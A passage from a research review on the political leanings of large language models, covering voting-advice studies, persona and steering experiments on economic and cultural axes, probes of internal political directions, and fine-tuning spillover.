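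Refusals also depend on the language and the amount of text in the prompt. With brief descriptions, Gemini refused 98% of the questions in German, 94% in French, 77% in Italian and 54% in Romansh. In German, its refusals fell to 21% with the detailed description and 13% with the full text. Grok's refusals in French rose from half of the questions with the brief description to 73% with the detailed one. Barmettler excluded Gemini from the Smartvote analysis because it refused 83.6% of those questions. Its few answers there would be weak evidence of how it responds when it has more information.

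### German voting advice applications

Germany's main voting advice application, the Wahl-O-Mat, lets users answer each statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". People used it more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election, according to *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024).

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, put the 38 statements from the 2025 election to open-weight models in German and English. All the models agreed more with left-wing than with right-wing parties. The researchers scored each model by giving every party imaginary seats in proportion to its agreement with the model, then averaging the seats' positions. They placed the parties at equal intervals in the order of parliament's seating: the Left at −1, the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at 0.5 and the far-right AfD at 1.

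The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the larger ones averaged 22%. These percentages understate how one-sided the answers can be. Suppose a model agrees with the five parties, from left to right, on 80%, 75%, 75%, 50% and 35% of the statements. Its score is only 18% left, although it agrees with the Left more than twice as often as with the AfD. If the model gave its whole vote to its closest party, its score would be 100% left. Exler and colleagues contrast the models with the parliament, which scores 37% right, but that figure comes from voters who each chose one party.

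The seating order also puts the Greens at the exact centre, so a model whose answers matched only theirs would count as perfectly balanced. On the GAL-TAN scale, the Greens would be near one end. The score therefore can't show whether larger models move left on economics, on culture or on both.

The effect of size may also arise because larger models answer more consistently, as Debevc and colleagues found on the Political Compass. Random answers would score close to zero here, and so would neutral answers throughout if all the parties took sides.

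The language effect was smaller than in Barmettler's most extreme cases. Translating the statements changed a model's score by 3.5 percentage points on average, and the models leaned slightly further left in English (15.0%) than in German (13.5%). One model, Simplescaling S1, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English, so some of these shifts may come from differences in how often a model answers neutrally.

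Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. Following the advice would have brought most respondents' votes closer to their own policy preferences. Gemini recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard calculation that matches respondents with the nearest party on the issues they care about. It hardly ever recommended the Left or the BSW.

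A model that leans left in its own answers therefore doesn't necessarily steer voters to the left. Gemini neglected both the BSW and the Left, possibly because it favours larger parties. Atkinson and Saproza could check this by hiding the party names and giving Gemini only the parties' positions. The BSW is hard to place on a single left-right scale because it is economically left-wing and culturally conservative, but that wouldn't explain the neglect of the Left, which is left-wing on both axes.

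## Assigned personas and steering: whether economic and cultural positions move separately

To test whether a model's economic and cultural positions are linked, researchers can assign it personas or alter its internal activity, then check whether shifting its position on one axis also shifts it on the other. Models can take mixed positions, such as economically left and culturally traditional, but they move less far toward these than toward familiar combinations. The reason is harder to establish.

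### Personas for the four corners

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave the 70 statements of 8Values to seven commercial models in May 2026, using 12 assigned personas. Each persona held a mild, firm or extreme version of one of four positions: economically left, economically right, libertarian or authoritarian. The persona accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in scores on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model accounted for under 3%. Sakhawat and colleagues had attributed over 90% of the variance on the same questionnaire to the model, but they kept the persona fixed and changed only the wording.

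With no persona, six of the seven models were economically left and all seven were progressive. The 12 personas moved them mostly along a line between left-progressive and right-traditional. Even a purely economic persona could change cultural answers. For Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max, the extreme left-wing persona moved the economic score less than the firm left-wing persona did, but it moved the society score further.

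Each of these personas took a side on only one axis, so the researchers wrote eight more that took a side on two. Four combined an economic view with a view on society, and four combined one with a view on government, from liberty to authority. In each set, two personas had matching views, such as left-wing and progressive, and two had mixed views, such as "The Faithful Distributist", who is left-wing and traditional. Scores on each axis run from 0 to 100, so each persona's target is a corner of a square. The researchers measured how far each model was from that corner, and how much of the square its four average positions enclosed.

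| Model | Distance to matching corners, society | Distance to mixed corners, society | Area, society | Gap, government | Area, government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 32.9% | −0.7 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 25.4 | 36.1 | 32.5% | 3.9 | 38.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 | 42.0 | 25.7% | 11.4 | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 | 31.9 | 44.8 | 23.2% | 2.7 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 43.7 | 49.5 | 12.7% | 4.2 | 12.8% |
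| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 11.3% | 10.7 | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 10.6% | 5.7 | 14.5% |

On the government axis, six of the seven models came 2.7 to 11.4 points nearer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two (p = 0.016). On the society axis, which is closer to what political scientists mean by a cultural axis, all seven did, by 5.8 to 12.9 points (p = 0.008). These p-values treat the models as independent, but the models' answers to individual questions shifted in very similar ways under the extreme personas. Each persona also had only one wording.

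If a model's economic and cultural positions always moved together, its four positions would lie on a line and enclose no area. Every model's positions enclosed at least a tenth of the square, and on the government axis the four widest-ranging models landed in all four requested quarters. A rough calculation for Grok on the society axis, assuming that each position lies on the straight line from the centre to the target corner, puts about 64% of the variance along the familiar diagonal and 36% along the mixed one. The correlation between its economic and cultural scores is then only about 0.27.

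### How much of the gap is coupling?

A diagonal gap can appear even when the axes are independent. Consider a hypothetical model that scores 86 on economics when told to be left-wing and 47 when told to be right-wing, whatever the persona's cultural views. On the society axis, it scores 86 when told to be progressive and 47 when told to be traditional, whatever the persona's economic views. It ends 20 points from the left-progressive corner and 66 from the right-traditional one, an average of 43, compared with 49 points from each mixed corner. The gap of 6 arises only because the model is easier to place on the left and progressive side, where most models start. Gemini's figures are almost the same.

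Independent axes can't explain all the results. If the axes were independent, the average distance to the mixed corners would be at most √2 (about 1.41) times the average distance to the matching corners. Grok's ratio on the society axis is 1.47, so its two scores must affect each other.

The government personas give more direct evidence of coupling. They did not mention the society axis, yet each model's society score varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model to the traditional side, while the other three, including the right-wing libertarian and left-wing authoritarian personas, left every model on the progressive side.

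The models moved much less on the diplomatic axis, which runs from world to nation. Under the original 12 personas, they stayed clustered near its centre. Nationalism is part of the cultural axis, GAL-TAN, so even the elements of that axis did not all move together.

### Labels that name both axes

Earlier persona studies used the Political Compass, whose social score partly measures how readily a model agrees with statements. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) gave the test to four small open-weight models, assigning them 200,000 short invented personas, most with no stated politics. It then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona and measured the change. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment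 with cleaned-up persona descriptions and added three models with at least 70 billion parameters.

The table shows effect sizes (Cohen's d), which divide the average shift by the spread of positions. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authority. Where there are two numbers, the first is from the 2024 study.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian", economic | "Right-authoritarian", social | "Left-libertarian", economic | "Left-libertarian", social |
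|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.84; 1.01 | 1.81; 1.93 | −1.82; 0.50 | −1.81; −1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.37; 2.99 | 2.51; 2.92 | 0.10; −0.54 | 0.59; −1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.72; 1.90 | 2.37; 1.77 | −0.12; 3.94 | 0.56; −0.90 |
| Zephyr 7B | 1.36; 1.68 | 1.65; 2.12 | −1.62; 1.08 | −2.10; −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.88 | 4.32 | −0.98 | −1.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.35 | 4.15 | −0.88 | −1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.67 | 5.71 | −1.81 | −2.75 |

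The right-authoritarian label moved models in the intended direction on both axes every time. The left-libertarian label did the same for the large models, but in the later study it moved three of the four small models to the economic right. The word "libertarian" may have contributed, since it usually implies support for free markets in American English. It can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral and Zephyr moved clearly to the left in the first study with the same label and questionnaire. Some other detail of the set-up, perhaps the persona descriptions or the prompt, must have reversed the effect, so the small models' economic shifts are poor evidence about how the axes are related.

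The large models' shifts don't show that the axes are coupled either, because each label specifies movement on both. The unlabelled personas are more informative. In the later study, those connected with business moved models to the right mainly on the economic axis. Those connected with politics were over-represented towards both the left-libertarian and the right-authoritarian corners.

The full set of unlabelled personas shows a similar pattern in the large models. Llama 3.1 70B's positions covered 62% of the left-libertarian quarter and 50% of the right-authoritarian one, compared with 38% and 42% of the mixed quarters. This pattern does not hold for the small models, which covered more of the right-libertarian quarter than of the right-authoritarian one.

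### A clear left-right axis in a shrunken population

Researchers also use personas to simulate the public. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) started with people in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. They gave open-weight models each person's background and self-placement on a numbered left-right scale, and asked the models to choose between the same pairs. They then used the choices to place people and proposals on a two-dimensional map.

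In the main comparisons, the variance among simulated people was 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among real people. Qwen3-32B's simulated population for Chile had only 6.2% of the human variance, yet it had a very clear left-right axis. A classifier could tell which side a simulated person was on 92.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for real people.

A visible axis requires only that the gap between left and right is large relative to the spread within each side. Diversity depends on the spread itself. An invented example with two equally large groups gives figures close to the real ones:

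| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of left and right groups | −1 and +1 | −0.6 and +0.6 |
| Standard deviation within each group, on both axes | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| Total variance | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| Sides guessed correctly from position | 67% | 92% |
| Share of variance along the left-right axis | 54% | 75% |

The simulated groups are closer together than the real ones, but the members of each group are so alike that the groups hardly overlap. In the last row, which matters for counting dimensions, the left-right axis explains more of the variance in the simulated population only because the other differences between people have mostly disappeared.

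The axis also came from the prompt. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia left out the self-placement, the classifier did worse than it would have by always guessing the larger group. Adding "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of the scale changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of Qwen3-32B's choices. In the Chilean simulation, it raised the correlation between how proposals divided the simulated left and right and how they divided real Chileans from −0.44 to 0.41. But agreement with individual people's choices rose by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and the lost diversity did not return.

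The variance figures may exaggerate the loss. The researchers rotated and rescaled each simulated map to match its proposals to the human ones as closely as possible. If they chose the scale by least squares, as is common, a poor match would shrink the map. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would reduce the variance to 9% of the original. The distances between proposals on the Chilean maps correlated at 0.14 at most.

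*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) does not have this problem and found a smaller loss of spread. It gave models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. Within each party, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 41% to 91% of the human standard deviation, which is about 17% to 83% of the variance.

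### Directions inside the model

Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a model processes text, each of its components produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a regression that predicts a label from these numbers, and its coefficients define a direction in the space of activations.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small models to begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They trained probes to predict each politician's left-right score on DW-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE that links successive Congresses. For politicians left out of the training, the best single probes' predictions had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the true scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

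Party explains much of this success. If the two parties are the same size and their scores don't overlap, a probe that could tell Democrats from Republicans but ordered the members of each party at random would still reach a correlation of 0.75. The probes reach 0.85, so they detect some differences within parties, but that figure overstates how well they do so.

The direction also applies beyond politicians. The same probes, without retraining, predicted the slant of 400 news outlets with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Kim and colleagues also added multiples of the direction to the activations while the models wrote short statements on nine subjects. Larger additions towards the conservative end produced more conservative text, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.61 between the size of the addition and the slant. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion. The subjects didn't include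 taxes, welfare or trade unions, so the experiment can't show whether the direction moves economic positions as well.

Finding one such direction does not show that there is only one, because a probe trained on a single score can return only a single direction. Suppose a model stores a politician's economic and cultural positions as two separate numbers, e and c, and the politician's DW-NOMINATE score is e + c. The probe will find the sum and predict the scores perfectly, and pushing along that direction will raise both numbers. The difference, e − c, which distinguishes a left-wing traditionalist from a right-wing progressive, is still in the model, but predicting the scores does not require the probe to find it. Congress has few members of either kind, so even a probe that confused the two numbers would fit the training data almost as well.

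*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of direction to steer models on other tasks, such as judging whether a text is biased, and to rate photographs. Zhang concludes that models have a single shared dimension for party, ideology and political imagery. These results show that the direction is general, but every test began with the same one-dimensional score. Zhang acknowledges that sources less tied to named politicians, such as party manifestos, might reveal partly distinct dimensions. Nourji (2026) extends the method to the European Parliament, again using a left-right score. Probes trained on European parties' GAL-TAN scores would better test for a second dimension.

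Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, wrote contrasting left and right statements for each of the four 8Values axes and used them to extract a separate direction for each axis from eight small models. In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and authority were similar in an early layer (correlation 0.85) but not in a late one (−0.17). Probes for the separate axes also identified the slant of new statements better than a single left-right probe did.

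This is good evidence that a model can represent economics and authority separately, but weaker evidence that it uses them separately when it answers. The statements for each axis covered different topics, so the directions may differ partly because taxes and policing involve different vocabulary. The published examples of steering concern only economic topics, taxing the rich and inheritance. A stronger test would steer a model along the economic direction and then score its answers about abortion or religion.

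### Learned bundles or overlapping questions

Bućan and colleagues consider two explanations for the diagonal. Models may have learned from human writing that certain economic and cultural positions usually go together, so that asking for one also produces the other. Alternatively, the questionnaire may link the axes, since some 8Values statements count towards more than one. The scoring alone could then produce a diagonal, as with the Spanish parliamentary map.

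A small overlap between the economic and cultural axes would be enough to produce the gaps in the study. A questionnaire might have four purely economic statements, four purely cultural ones and two that count equally on both axes, where the left-wing answer is also the progressive one. Someone left-wing and progressive could score exactly at their corner, but someone left-wing and traditional would have to compromise on the two shared statements and could get no closer than about 24 points to theirs. That gap is larger than any in the study, although both people answered as accurately as the questionnaire allows.

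Researchers could measure this effect without questioning a model, because the scoring weights are public. They could calculate the minimum distance to each corner that any set of answers can achieve. Subtracting that minimum from each model's distance would give a fairer estimate of how far the model falls short.

Evidence from other instruments suggests that models do learn to bundle economic and cultural positions, however much this contributes to the 8Values result. According to Debevc and colleagues, no Political Compass statement affects both scores, yet the large models' personas still tended to fall along the diagonal on that test. However, the invented personas may already have bundled these positions.

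Bang and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing simulated respondents with the real people they were based on, using ordinary survey questions. Simulated answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1 Sol produced the most extreme figures, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have encouraged consistency.

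Training can produce the same spillover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers and another on the same questions with left-leaning answers. The first copy also moved right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while the second moved left on these topics. Kamal and colleagues had found that training on even neutral text shifts a model's scores on both the Political Compass and 8Values, but a general side effect of training would not push the two copies in opposite directions.

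The model may be learning a type of person more than a position on an axis. Graham and colleagues also trained a version to express a preference for classical music in a snobbish tone. That version generally moved right but became more left-wing on the environment. They suggest that a snobbish music professor doesn't correspond neatly to right-wing politics.

Models also seem to bundle positions partly because they are filling gaps in their prompts. Bang and colleagues' original prompts contained little about a person's politics beyond party and ideology, so following the party line was a sensible guess. The researchers then gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and, for many, specific disagreements with their own side. They also sharpened the answers and adjusted them to match how each party's supporters had answered in a separate half of the survey sample. With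 all these changes, the correlation between unrelated subjects on one survey fell from 1.73 times the human level to 1.10 times.
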